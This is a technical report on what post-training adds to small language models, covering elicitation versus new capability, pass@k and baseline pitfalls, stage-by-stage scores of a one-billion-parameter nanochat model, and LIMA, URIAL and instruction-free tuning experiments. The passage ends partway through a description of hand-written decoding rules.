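# What post-training adds to a small language model beyond format and behaviour

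## Pretraining, post-training and how to tell a new ability from a new habit

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it in two phases. In pretraining, they use a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the network's parameters (the numbers it computes with) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. The result is called a base model. In post-training, they train the base model further on far less data to shape how it responds, for example, so that it answers questions, keeps to a format, declines some requests or works through a sum step by step. Small models, with up to about 4 billion parameters, go through the same two phases as the largest ones.

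Test scores usually rise after post-training, sometimes several-fold. Researchers disagree about how much of that rise comes from abilities the base model lacked and how much comes from changes in behaviour that draw on what it learned in pretraining. They disagree partly because they measure different things.

### What a base model does with a question

A base model continues text. After "What is the capital of Portugal?" it may well write "Lisbon", but it may also write a second question or a row of answer options, because the web is full of quiz sheets and forum threads. It also tends to keep writing after the answer. When Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, put benchmark questions to the 1.5-billion-parameter base model of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, almost every output ran to the limit of 2,048 tokens. OpenAI's early code-writing models, Codex, would go on to write extra functions,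 so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, had to cut the output wherever a new function began.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers to prompts. It uses next-token prediction, as pretraining does, but the text is now a conversation in a chat template, a set of special tokens that mark whose turn it is. Each answer ends with a stop token, so the model learns to follow a question with an answer and then the stop token. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) added a new stop token because pretraining might have given the existing end-of-text token another meaning.

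In preference training, people or another model judge which answers to the same prompt are better, and training makes answers like those more likely and answers like the rejected ones less likely. This mostly changes tone, length, helpfulness and refusals. It can also improve accuracy, but only to the extent that the judges recognise and reward accurate answers.

In outcome reinforcement learning (outcome RL), the model samples answers to a problem and a program checks each final answer, so training needs no example answers or judges. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward as 1 if the answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the model's parameters to maximise the expected reward, which makes the correct samples more probable and the wrong ones less so. Because the model learns only from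 its own output, it has no correct answer to reinforce when every sample on a problem is wrong.

### Four things that training could add

Post-training most visibly changes the format of a model's answers and where they stop. The base model wrote "Lisbon" and then nineteen more quiz questions when asked for the capital of Portugal, while the post-trained model writes "Lisbon" and ends its turn.

Training can also elicit an ability, which means making a model show reliably what it could already do with some prompt or in some samples. For example, a base model might split an 84-euro restaurant bill among seven people correctly in three samples out of ten, and do so nearly every time after training. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* compares elicitation to a Formula 1 season, in which a team starts with a given chassis and engine and then gains a lot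 of speed from aerodynamics and tuning.

In this report, a model has a "new capability" if it succeeds at a kind of task that the earlier model failed at even with a fair prompt and many samples. A new procedure would qualify, such as long division for a model that had failed at it under every prompt before post-training and could afterwards do it on numbers absent from its training examples. New facts are a separate case, because the base model doesn't contain them. For example, it can at best guess the opening hours of a library built after the developers collected the pretraining text.

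The hard distinction is between eliciting a procedure and teaching a new one, partly because a base model may already be able to do the individual steps. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes whether a base model produces complete solutions when sampled from whether it can carry out each step when the prompt names that step. A model can be capable of every step without ever combining them, so training that teaches it to combine them adds a new ability.

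### The hypothesis that set the question

Later work debates the superficial alignment hypothesis of Zhou and colleagues. They wrote that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, their word for post-training, "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model has already learnt many ways of writing, and post-training selects the one a helpful assistant uses. They inferred that a rather small set of examples should be enough, and offered as evidence a 65-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 1,000 of them.

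The hypothesis is hard to judge as stated because "knowledge" and "capability" can each mean several things. Suppose a base model completes "The capital of Burkina Faso is" with "Ouagadougou" but responds to "What is the capital of Burkina Faso?" with more questions. Post-training that teaches it to answer adds knowledge only if "knowledge" means answering when asked, rather than being able to complete the sentence.

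The choice of measure can reverse which of two models appears more capable. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 base model, one on the 1,000 general examples from LIMA and the other on 1,000 worked problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic word problems. On the GSM8K test, the LIMA model got 14.7% right and the GSM8K model 46.5%. Yet when another language model, GPT-4o, compared their answers to the same problems, it chose the LIMA model's answer 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K model's 0.24%.

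Counting right answers is clearly the better way to measure arithmetic, but even that does not show what training added. Raghavendra and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by type and found that formatting errors levelled off after about 100 training examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with more. They took this as a sign that pretraining does not supply all of a model's capabilities, but allowed that the models might be learning to apply their reasoning more effectively. The fall in reasoning errors fits both explanations. Interconnects rejects the word "superficial" because post-training can change performance far beyond style, but it still treats most gains as elicitation and concedes that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new. Pretraining text is so vast that some version of the skill was probably in it. Testing the earlier model can help, and three such tests are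 in common use.

### A fair baseline

Before crediting training with a gain, researchers should test the base model in a format familiar from pretraining. The prompt might give a few solved problems followed by the new one, or use a plain "Question:" and "Answer:" layout, with the output cut where the next question begins. Researchers often don't do this properly. In the 2025 essay *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported scores for the untrained model well below the official ones. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did under a correct evaluation. Proper answer formats, better answer parsing, the recommended sampling settings and a few examples in the prompt would have matched such gains without training.

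The baseline score can also be too high. Solved examples in a prompt show the model how to lay out an answer, but they may also show it a method, in which case the score partly reflects the examples. Yue and colleagues therefore left them out and gave the base model the same bare prompt as the trained one, accepting that many of its outputs would be badly formatted or make no sense. The prompt with examples still seems better for measuring what training adds, because an ability that four solved problems can bring out did not need a change to the parameters. The examples should be ordinary ones that don't spell out a method tailored to the test.

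### Repeated sampling

Sampling many answers from a model shows more of what it can do than a single answer, which shows what it does by default. The usual measures are pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is right, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right.

Suppose a model gets a problem right 5% of the time. The chance that 64 independent tries all fail is 0.95^64, or about 4%, so the chance of at least one success (pass@64) is about 96%. If outcome RL then raises the model's success rate on the first try (pass@1) to 90%, the gain is elicitation, because the model could already solve the problem, as its earlier pass@64 shows. Pass@1 alone would make the gain look like a new capability.

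In practice nobody knows the 5% in advance. Researchers draw n samples, count the c that are right, and use the estimator that Chen and colleagues set out:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so the fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain no right answer. If one of four samples is right, three of the six possible pairs don't include it, so pass@2 is 50%. Putting the measured success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k instead gives 44%, and this estimate is too low on average. The figure for a whole benchmark is the average over its problems.

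The property behind pass@k is coverage: whether the model gives a right answer enough probability for it to turn up in sampling. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, make this exact. Let π be a source of good responses and π̂ the model. Their coverage profile is

Cov_N = P[ π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N ]

with the response y drawn from π. It is the chance that a good response is one to which the model gives no more than 1/N of the probability it has under π, so a low value is good. They prove that a good profile is both necessary and sufficient for drawing N answers and keeping the best one to work. They also show that pretraining loss, the usual measure of a base model, can improve while coverage gets worse. For reinforcement learning they claim less, only that some form of coverage is thought necessary. An experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training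 of Language Models* (2026) points the same way: an 8-billion-parameter base model that lacked coverage of the target behaviour failed to learn it from right-or-wrong rewards.

Pass@k misleads most easily when a model gets answers right by luck. If a model has any chance of solving a problem, its pass@k approaches 100% as k grows, however that chance arises. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, found that a 7-billion-parameter model "solved" an entire set of probability problems within 8,192 tries, on a test with only 30 distinct answers. Random guessing among 30 equally likely answers would succeed within 64 tries about 89% of the time. They propose reporting the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its samples, which distinguishes a model that is right half the time on every problem from one that is always right on half of them. Another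 safeguard is to read the solutions. Yue and colleagues did this for the 25 hardest GSM8K problems their base model had solved, and found at least one sample with sound reasoning for 24 of them. Guessing evidently played little part there, since the answer can be any number.

A low pass@k can mislead too. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has only a 6% chance of solving it in 64. Qu trained a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma that solved none of 150 held-out problems in 64 tries each, and outcome RL still taught it to solve many of them. This was possible because the model had already solved 6 of its 2,000 training prompts at least once before the RL, according to the training logs. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature (the setting that controls how varied the samples are) was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, so a comparison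 at a single temperature can favour small or large k. A claim that a model never produces an answer therefore applies only to the number of tries and the settings tested. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) accordingly treats pass@k as informative about a model's limits but not exhaustive.

### Altered tasks

A model that has learned a procedure should be able to use it on off-distribution problems, which differ from the training examples in content, length or wording, while a model that has learned only what the training problems look like should fail on them. Dragoi and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been post-trained, trained it further on five families of maths problems, and tested it on altered versions. Before this training, the model solved 15% of the altered problems in at least one sample out of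 five, and 1% in at least four out of five. After outcome RL with GRPO, a common algorithm, the figures were 23% and 12%. Some of the gain therefore carried over to the altered problems, and the share solved reliably rose more than the share solved at least once.

A higher score on unfamiliar material can still come from a change in format. Lyu studied four models that developers had trained from three 7-billion-parameter base models by outcome RL on mathematics. Each was compared with its base model on multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Scored with answer-reading programs copied from public code, the trained models gained an average of 22.5 points. Many of these programs look first for a letter inside a box, a convention of maths training. The base models tended to write "The correct answer is B" in plain text and got no credit for it. When a single program read stated answers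 in either form, the average gain fell to 4.0 points, so 82% of the original gain came from where the models put their answers.

Failure on an altered task is also ambiguous, because the alteration may make the task harder as well as less familiar. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a ten-step problem about 90% of the time and a fifty-step problem about 61% of the time, even though it uses the same procedure for both. A fair test needs altered problems of similar difficulty, or at least a count of the steps in each problem.

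### Why size matters

A model stores what it has learned about the world in its parameters, so a small model has less room for facts, a limit that researchers express in bits per parameter. A small model also does less computation per token, because it usually has fewer or narrower layers. Writing out intermediate steps partly makes up for this, since each written token adds another pass through the layers. A small model may therefore improve a good deal just by getting into the habit of showing its working, without learning any new facts or arithmetic.

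Results from larger models are therefore an uncertain guide to small ones. Raghavendra and colleagues found that 70-billion-parameter models improved faster with added examples than 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. In the one 32-billion-parameter pair that Lyu could analyse, format accounted for about 2% of the reported gain, compared with 82% at 7 billion parameters, though the training recipe also differed. There is no figure for the 1.5-billion-parameter base model because its run-on outputs contained too few answers that the program could read.

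## A one-billion-parameter chat model scored after each training stage

In August 2026 Julian Minder, of the Anthropic Fellows program, trained a 973-million-parameter chat model and published the scores it got after pretraining, after SFT and after outcome RL. He used nanochat, a compact open-source program by Andrej Karpathy that takes a model through all three stages. The model was the control in a study of the effects of planting correlations in pretraining data, so Minder did not alter its data. This makes it a convenient case for seeing which stage brought which gain.

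### Pretraining

Minder pretrained the model on a single pass through 7.35 billion tokens of ClimbMix, Nvidia's collection of filtered English web text. He then tested it on CORE, an average over 22 tasks on which 0 means chance and 1 means every answer is right. The base model scored 0.2485, according to *pretraining-priors-d26-base* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where Minder's account name is jkminder. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of a model OpenAI released in 2019, scores 0.2565. The two scores are effectively equal, because CORE varies by about 0.0165 from run to run.

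CORE suits a base model because the model doesn't have to answer in conversation. As Wang (2026) points out in notes on the nanochat code, the CORE tasks use only the probabilities the model assigns to text, and the model generates nothing. In an example from Mintlify's *core eval* documentation page, five solved examples come before the prompt "The capital of France is", and the candidates are London, Paris and Berlin. The model is correct if it gives Paris the highest probability.

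### One conversation as the model reads it

The nanochat vocabulary includes nine special tokens. Only one, which marks the start of a document, occurs in pretraining. The other eight first appear in SFT. Four open and close the user's and assistant's turns, and four enclose calculator calls and their results.

In *nanochat-d24*, Nekochu (2026) trained a 1.38-billion-parameter model with the same pipeline and shows an example conversation in this form. The user asks for the total price of three apples at $2 each and five oranges at $1 each. The model receives a single sequence of tokens: the document marker, the marker that opens the user's turn, the question, the marker that closes the user's turn, and the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The answer starts with a few words about the apples, followed by a marker that opens a calculator call, the expression 3*2, and a marker that closes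 the call. The result, 6, comes next between two more markers. The assistant's text then repeats the 6 and goes on to the oranges. The last line gives the final answer, 11, after four hash signs, followed immediately by the stop token, which is the marker that closes the assistant's turn.

The 6 comes from nanochat's "engine", the program that runs the model, rather than from the model itself. When the model closes a calculator call, the engine evaluates the expression and inserts the result into the text, according to the Mintlify documentation. In the "5 + 2" example in Silberstein's *chapter 26*, part of a guide to nanochat, the model only writes the calculator call and then repeats the result.

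In SFT on such conversations, the training program computes the loss (a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct next token less probability) only on the tokens the assistant has to produce. The model receives the user's question and the calculator's results as input but is not penalised for predicting them badly. Without this restriction, training would also teach the model to write users' questions, which a developer rarely wants. The forum post *When doing supervised fine-tuning on chat data* calls omitting this restriction by far the most common mistake its author sees in empirical alignment research.

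The stop token counts as part of the assistant's turn, so the loss covers it. Training makes the stop token more probable at the end of each example answer, where it is the correct next token, and less probable earlier in the answer, where some other token is correct. The model thus learns where an answer ends the same way it learns which word comes next. It could not have learned this in pretraining, where the token never occurred. The engine halts as soon as the token appears. If a developer left the stop token out of the loss, the model might answer well and then keep writing, as base models do.

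### What the fine-tuning scores measure

Minder's SFT data contained 789,759 conversations, of which 460,341 were everyday chats. Another 299,526 came from 99,842 practice questions for MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers dozens of academic and professional subjects, with each question used three times. The remaining 29,892 were the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, each used four times. The data totalled about 488 million tokens, a fifteenth of the number used in pretraining.

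The scores in jkminder's *pretraining-priors-d26-sft* rose steeply on three multiple-choice tests, where random guessing would give about 25%. The score on ARC-Easy, which covers school science, rose from 25.08% to 62.33%. On the harder ARC-Challenge it rose from 22.78% to 49.66%, and on MMLU from 22.99% to 37.16%. GSM8K rose only from zero to 0.76%, and HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, from zero to 2.44%.

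The base model scored at chance because the evaluation wraps every question in the chat template, whose markers the model had never seen. A base model on a par with GPT-2 XL must already have known some science, so the rise to three in five school questions answered correctly can't all be science learnt from the fairly small amount of text it was then trained on.

In the evaluation code, which drixo's *nanochatt / scripts /chat_eval.py* reproduces, the prompt contains a question with lettered options and no solved examples, and it ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The program takes the available letter with the highest probability as the next token, even if some other token is far more probable. A base model therefore can't lose points by rambling, or by putting its answer where a program fails to find it, as happened with the boxed letters that Lyu studied. The base model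 scored 25% because the letter it made most probable had almost nothing to do with the question.

The unfamiliar markers in the prompt could be responsible, and so could the need to answer with a letter. In CORE's capital-of-France example, the model only has to prefer the right answer's own words. A model could have learned that plants take in carbon dioxide and still have no tendency to write "C" when that is option C.

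Minder warns against reading the gain as new capability. He thinks it mostly measures format-following, plus some knowledge from the MMLU practice questions. The format-following explanation is well supported, since Nekochu's base model also scored at chance under the template, with 23.9% on ARC-Easy, and reached 52.6% after SFT. Results from a weaker base model are consistent with SFT mainly bringing out what a model learned in pretraining. *nanochat d24 base champion* reports a CORE score of only 0.1514, and the chat models derived from it reach about 27.4% on MMLU. This is weak evidence, though, because the training recipes differ and a weaker model may also learn less from practice questions.

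The part about knowledge is harder to check. MMLU practice questions make up 38% of Minder's SFT conversations, so the model had many chances to learn facts from them. According to a comment in nanochat's fine-tuning script, in drixo's *nanochat-train / scripts /chat_sft.py*, the questions are meant to teach multiple choice, which is a format. They may well teach both facts and format. Separating the two effects would require repeating the SFT with practice questions whose facts are irrelevant to the tests, which Minder had no reason to do for his study.

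### Reinforcement learning on GSM8K

The RL stage reused the GSM8K training problems without the worked answers. At each step the program drew 16 problems and the model wrote 16 answers to each, 256 samples in total. The program subtracted the average reward for a problem from each answer's reward, which was 1 or 0, and used the difference to make that answer more or less probable. If one answer in 16 is right, the average is 0.0625, so the difference is +0.9375 for the right answer and −0.0625 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, every difference is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the model's update.

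At the start of RL, most problems must have produced no right answer in 16 tries. If the model had a 1.74% chance of solving each problem, the same as its test score before RL, it would have solved only about a quarter of them at least once. The true share may have been higher, because the model had already trained on these problems four times in SFT. RL went through nearly every problem once in 467 steps, which took a little more than an hour of computing. The model generated almost 120,000 answers in that time.

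The table gives the scores at each stage. It has two columns for the SFT model because Minder published two sets of scores for it, one on the model's own page and one in jkminder's *pretraining-priors-d26-rl*.

| Test | Base | SFT (SFT page) | SFT (RL page) | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.00% | 0.76% | 1.74% | 16.83% |
| ARC-Easy | 25.08% | 62.33% | 63.09% | 60.40% |
| ARC-Challenge | 22.78% | 49.66% | 49.91% | 48.04% |
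| MMLU | 22.99% | 37.16% | 37.57% | 36.56% |
| HumanEval | 0.00% | 2.44% | 6.10% | 3.05% |
| ChatCORE | −0.0111 | 0.2041 | 0.2172 | 0.2264 |

ChatCORE is the average over the five tests of

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

where chance is 0.25 for the multiple-choice tests and 0 for the other two.

In the RL page's figures, GSM8K accuracy rose from 1.74% to 16.83%, or from 23 to 222 of the 1,319 test problems, while scores on the other four tests all fell. The rise in ChatCORE comes entirely from GSM8K, since ChatCORE averaged over only those four tests fell from 0.267 to 0.241.

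### Why 23 plus 58 came out as 58

Minder also asked the finished model "What is 23 plus 58?" The correct answer is 81, but the model replied that it needed to add the two numbers together, and then that "23 plus 58 equals 58". When he wrote the question with a plus sign, the reply stopped at "The sum is 23 + 58 =". He concludes that the model improved on word problems in the training format but still can't calculate.

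The model can't add two-digit numbers but solves a sixth of GSM8K, probably because it can use a calculator. nanochat's evaluation generates answers through the engine, which does the arithmetic whenever the model calls for it, and Minder's GSM8K scores presumably include that help. The model still has to read the story, pick the numbers to combine, write the expression and copy the result. RL rewarded only the final number, so leaving the arithmetic to the engine didn't reduce the reward.

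The two failed replies look a lot like the training format with the calculator missing. The SFT model Minder published has no working calculator, and the RL version probably doesn't either. In the training answers, a calculator call follows the equals sign, and the next number in the assistant's text is a copy of the calculator's result just before it. In one failed reply, there is no result to copy, and the number just before is 58. The other reply breaks off exactly where a call would begin. This explanation is a guess from two replies, but it could easily be tested by asking for a few hundred sums with the calculator on and off.

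RL may have improved the model's ability to turn a story into the right expression, which would be the most interesting outcome, or it may have made the model call the calculator and lay out its final answer more dependably. Either would raise the GSM8K score, but RL did not teach the model addition. Other nanochat runs suggest that a good part of the gain came from more dependable calculator use and answer layout. Nekochu's model scored 10.2% on GSM8K after SFT and 16.5% after RL, and a run that Silberstein describes in *chapter 28* of his guide reached 13% before any RL. Minder's model had trained on the same GSM8K problems four times and scored 1.74% before RL, yet it finished about level with Nekochu's. It seems likely that something other than the difficulty of the problems was holding Minder's model back, and that RL fixed it.

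### How far to trust the numbers

Minder ran the RL stage only once on this model, so how much the result varies between random seeds is unknown. Three runs of the SFT stage gave ChatCORE scores between 0.2172 and 0.2198, but RL can vary more than SFT. The closest thing to a second RL run is the treated model in his study, which went through the same stages after pretraining on the altered data and had almost the same CORE score. It reached 13.65% on GSM8K, which suggests that another run would also produce a large gain, though probably not one of exactly the same size.

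The two sets of scores for the SFT model are a more awkward problem. Minder presents them as scores for the same model and gives no reason for the difference. One set corresponds to solving 10 problems on GSM8K and 4 of the 164 on HumanEval, and the other to solving 23 and 10. The two ChatCORE values differ by 0.0131, which is more than the 0.0092 that RL added. Another SFT run might explain the difference, although the three repeats are so close together that they count against this. A change in the evaluation might also explain it.

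The discrepancy makes little difference for GSM8K, where the rise is either 15 or 16 points, but it changes the direction of the HumanEval result. RL either cut the number of solved problems from 10 to 5 or raised it from 4 to 5, and either change is weak evidence. Both sets of scores show losses of between 0.6 and 2.7 points on ARC and MMLU, but in Nekochu's run ARC-Easy and MMLU each rose by 0.3 points after RL and ARC-Challenge fell by 0.6. Training on GSM8K seems to lower scores on other benchmarks only slightly, if at all.

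### Two other models scored by stage

Karpathy released nanochat in October 2025 with a smaller model of his own. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, gives its size as about 561 million parameters and the cost of training it as about $100. The pipeline then had an extra stage, midtraining, which introduced the chat template with 568,000 examples of chat, MMLU practice questions and GSM8K problems. The SFT stage that followed was short, at 21,400 examples, about 3,400 of them ARC training questions. Karpathy's README, in diffley's copy of *nanochat*, gives these scores:

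| Test | After midtraining | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 35.61% | 38.76% | – |
| ARC-Challenge | 28.75% | 28.07% | – |
| MMLU | 31.11% | 31.51% | – |
| GSM8K | 2.50% | 4.55% | 7.58% |
| HumanEval | 6.71% | 8.54% | – |

The README gives only a CORE score, 0.2219, for the base model. This leaves out zeros and chance-level results that would have been misleading, but it also means that the scores do not measure the largest change, from a model that had never seen a conversation to one that answers in the template. The later changes are small. SFT included training questions for both ARC tests, but it added three points on ARC-Easy and lost a little on ARC-Challenge. RL raised the number of GSM8K problems solved from 60 to 100. Karpathy reports no other test after RL, so any losses like Minder's would not show.

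Siri got different results with a much heavier recipe. *From Base to Reasoning Model* took Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, a base model about the same size as Minder's, through midtraining, SFT, preference training and outcome RL. GSM8K rose from about 2% to 34% in midtraining, barely changed in SFT and preference training, and reached 72% in the best RL run. The share of prompts on which the model followed every formatting instruction rose only from 13% to 15% in midtraining, then to 46% in SFT. Siri calls the SFT stage a change of format and helpfulness and credits RL with a real improvement in reasoning. But the midtraining used 35 billion tokens rich in maths, code and logic, repeated four times, which is 19 times as much text as Minder's model saw in all its pretraining. A stage of that size can teach a model a great deal, so RL started from a model that had learned far more than the one in either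 nanochat run.

### What a fair baseline would add

Neither nanochat table includes the base model prompted with a few solved questions in plain text. On the multiple-choice tests, it would be worth scoring the base model both by the letter it prefers and by the answer text it prefers. Suppose it got 27% on ARC-Easy by letter and 55% by text. Minder's SFT model got 62%, so new knowledge would be needed to explain at most 7 of its 37 points of improvement, and the rest would come from learning to name a letter in a chat. If the base model stayed near chance both ways, the practice questions would account for much more of the improvement. The same measurement would fill the empty base column in Karpathy's table and show how much of the 31% on MMLU the model could already achieve before midtraining.

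GSM8K is harder to compare fairly, because the base model would also need the calculator. The evaluation program could fill in the result whenever the model writes a sum and an equals sign. Otherwise the measured gain from post-training would include arithmetic that the engine did.

Even a baseline for the base model would leave open what RL did to the SFT model. The SFT model's pass@k on the test problems would show how much of the jump from 1.74% to 16.83% was elicitation, and nanochat's evaluation script can already draw several samples per problem.

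## Assistant behaviour with little or no training

Minder fine-tuned his one-billion-parameter model on almost 800,000 conversations. Three experiments from 2023 and 2024 suggest that an assistant's basic behaviour, answering the question and then stopping, requires far less data than that and may not require any change to the parameters. The models in these experiments had at least 7 billion parameters, and there is much less evidence for small models.

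### A thousand chosen examples

For LIMA, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on 1,000 prompts with good answers, about 750,000 tokens in total. They took 600 from the advice sites Stack Exchange and wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They kept the prompts varied and the style of the answers uniform.

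Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an older OpenAI model. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. The researchers graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and judged 25 excellent, 19 adequate and 6 failures.

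LIMA's 1,000 training examples included no conversations longer than one exchange, and in ten live chats the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. Zhou and colleagues added 30 example dialogues and trained again from the base model, which cut the failures to 1 of 46 turns. Ten chats is a small test, but 30 dialogues are unlikely to have taught the model to converse from scratch.

Preference ratings are poor evidence about ability, though. A crowd worker who finds an answer clear and friendly may not check whether it is true, and in Raghavendra and colleagues' arithmetic test GPT-4o strongly preferred the less accurate model. All five models that LIMA was compared with had been through post-training, so the comparison doesn't show what LLaMA could do before training on the 1,000 examples. The argument that LIMA's abilities came from pretraining rests on the small size of the training set.

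### Comparing models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence. They had a tuned model answer 1,000 prompts, always taking its most probable next token. At every position, they gave the base model the prompt and the tuned model's answer so far, and checked how highly the base model ranked the tuned model's next token.

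The base model ranked the tuned model's chosen token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens outside the top three, called "shifted", mostly concerned style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "cannot" and the start of "Remember". In an answer about the smallest dog breed, the base model also ranked first the tokens for "Chihuahua" and the facts about the breed's size. Shifted tokens were most common near the start of answers. Results were similar across three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, including two in which the tuned model had been trained with SFT only.

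These percentages overstate how similar the two models are in use, because the base model always continues from text that the tuned model wrote. With a 77.7% chance of matching the tuned model's choice each time, the base model writing on its own would match ten choices in a row only about 8% of the time. A different first word can lead it to write a list of further questions instead of an answer.

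Tokens also differ in how much they matter. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, give an example in which a model has to add pastry prices of $204, $160 and $330. The tuned model correctly wrote $694, but the base model's top choice for the first digit was 8. This difference determines whether the answer is right, but a count of shifted tokens treats it the same as an added "Thank you".

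### A prompt in place of tuning

If tuning mostly changes style, a prompt might supply the style instead. Lin and colleagues wrote such a prompt, called URIAL, which describes a helpful, honest and polite assistant and then gives three example questions with answers. The answers are friendly, use numbered points where appropriate and end with a short summary. One question is about the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and its answer explains the ethical problem and offers constructive advice. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long and stays the same for every user, with the user's question added at the end. Markers show where each answer begins and ends, so the base model can copy when to stop as well as the style.

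GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness and factual accuracy, and ChatGPT rated their safety. Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a bare template and 4.33 with URIAL, while Meta's chat version of the same model averaged 4.47. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, higher than the 4.44 of the developer's tuned version.

Much of this depended on how polished the prompt was. With plainly written example answers and no opening description, Llama-2-7B averaged only 3.18. Even its score for factual accuracy was lower, at 3.56 compared with 4.16 for URIAL. URIAL's three fixed examples can't contain the facts for hundreds of unrelated questions, so either a well-organised answer draws out more of the model's existing knowledge, or GPT-4 overrates the accuracy of polished answers.

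Later tests of URIAL were less favourable. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) used MT-Bench, which asks a question and then a follow-up. In all nine pairs it compared, the base model with URIAL had a lower average score than the developer's tuned model. The gap was small for the first version of Mistral-7B (6.67 against 6.85), which Lin and colleagues had also tested, but large for the newer Llama-3-8B (5.75 against 7.86). URIAL did especially badly on follow-ups, partly because its examples contain none. Extending the examples to two turns raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned model's 7.73.

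They also found that the sampling settings mattered more than Lin and colleagues had made clear. URIAL always takes the most probable token and penalises repetition. With these settings and no examples, the second version of the Mistral-7B base model scored 6.61 on first questions, compared to 7.00 with URIAL's prompt. So the base model already answered fairly well once the settings kept it from drifting off topic or repeating itself.

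The questions in URIAL's examples mattered very little. In a further test on the same model, the three answers alone scored 6.94, compared with 6.99 for the complete pairs. The three questions without answers scored 5.90, which was worse than using no examples.

### Training without the instructions

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues got a similar result by training in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024). They fine-tuned two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, on LIMA's answers, with every instruction replaced by an empty string. Ordinary SFT raises p(answer | instruction), the probability of an answer given its instruction. This "response tuning" raises only p(answer), because the training data contain good answers but not the instructions they belong to.

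They measured the effect with AlpacaEval, in which a language model picks the better of two answers and a correction removes the advantage of longer ones. They always compared against the same base model after ordinary SFT on LIMA, so a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. The table also includes their other experiments.

| Change to the base model | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
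| LIMA answers without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| 1,000 GSM8K problems with solutions | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 571 poems with titles | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 374 Python tasks with code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 recipes with titles | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 chess games with player ratings | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4% | – |

Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the LIMA answers that start by restating the question, about a tenth of the total, and OLMo's win rate after response tuning stayed at 43.3%. These restatements therefore probably don't explain why response tuning works. Developers now often mix instruction data into pretraining, which could also explain the result, but this is less likely for OLMo because its developers did not do so intentionally.

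Hewitt and colleagues favour the explanation that the base model already links questions to answers. They tested whether it gives an instruction's own answer a higher probability than an answer to some other instruction. Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time before any tuning and 77.4% after ordinary SFT. On this account, good answers are at first less probable than other text a base model might write, such as more questions. Response tuning makes good answers in general more probable, and the existing link between questions and answers then makes one that fits the question more probable than the others. The test is easy, however, because a model can often rule out an answer about tax law to a question about tiramisu from the topic alone.

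Training on a narrow task worked less well, but its success is more surprising because the example answers were unsuitable for most of the test questions. When asked how US states got their names, the model trained on poems explained the names in ordinary prose. The model trained on GSM8K did much the same, though GSM8K-trained models often still ended their answers with the dataset's four hash signs and a number. Only the model trained on chess failed, answering almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because nearly all chess games open with one of a few moves, which makes the start of the output very predictable.

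### Three rules and no training

Their last experiment left the parameters alone. At each step, a short hand-written program gives every token a score, and these scores adjust the base model's probabilities:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Here w is a possible next token, x is the text so far, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The program turns scores into p_rules in such a way that a score of s multiplies a token's probability by e^s relative to a token with a score of zero. It has three rules:

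- **Stopping.** The stop token's score is 15 × (length of the answer) / 250. After 50 tokens this makes stopping about 20 times as probable as it would otherwise be, and after 200 tokens about 160,000 times.
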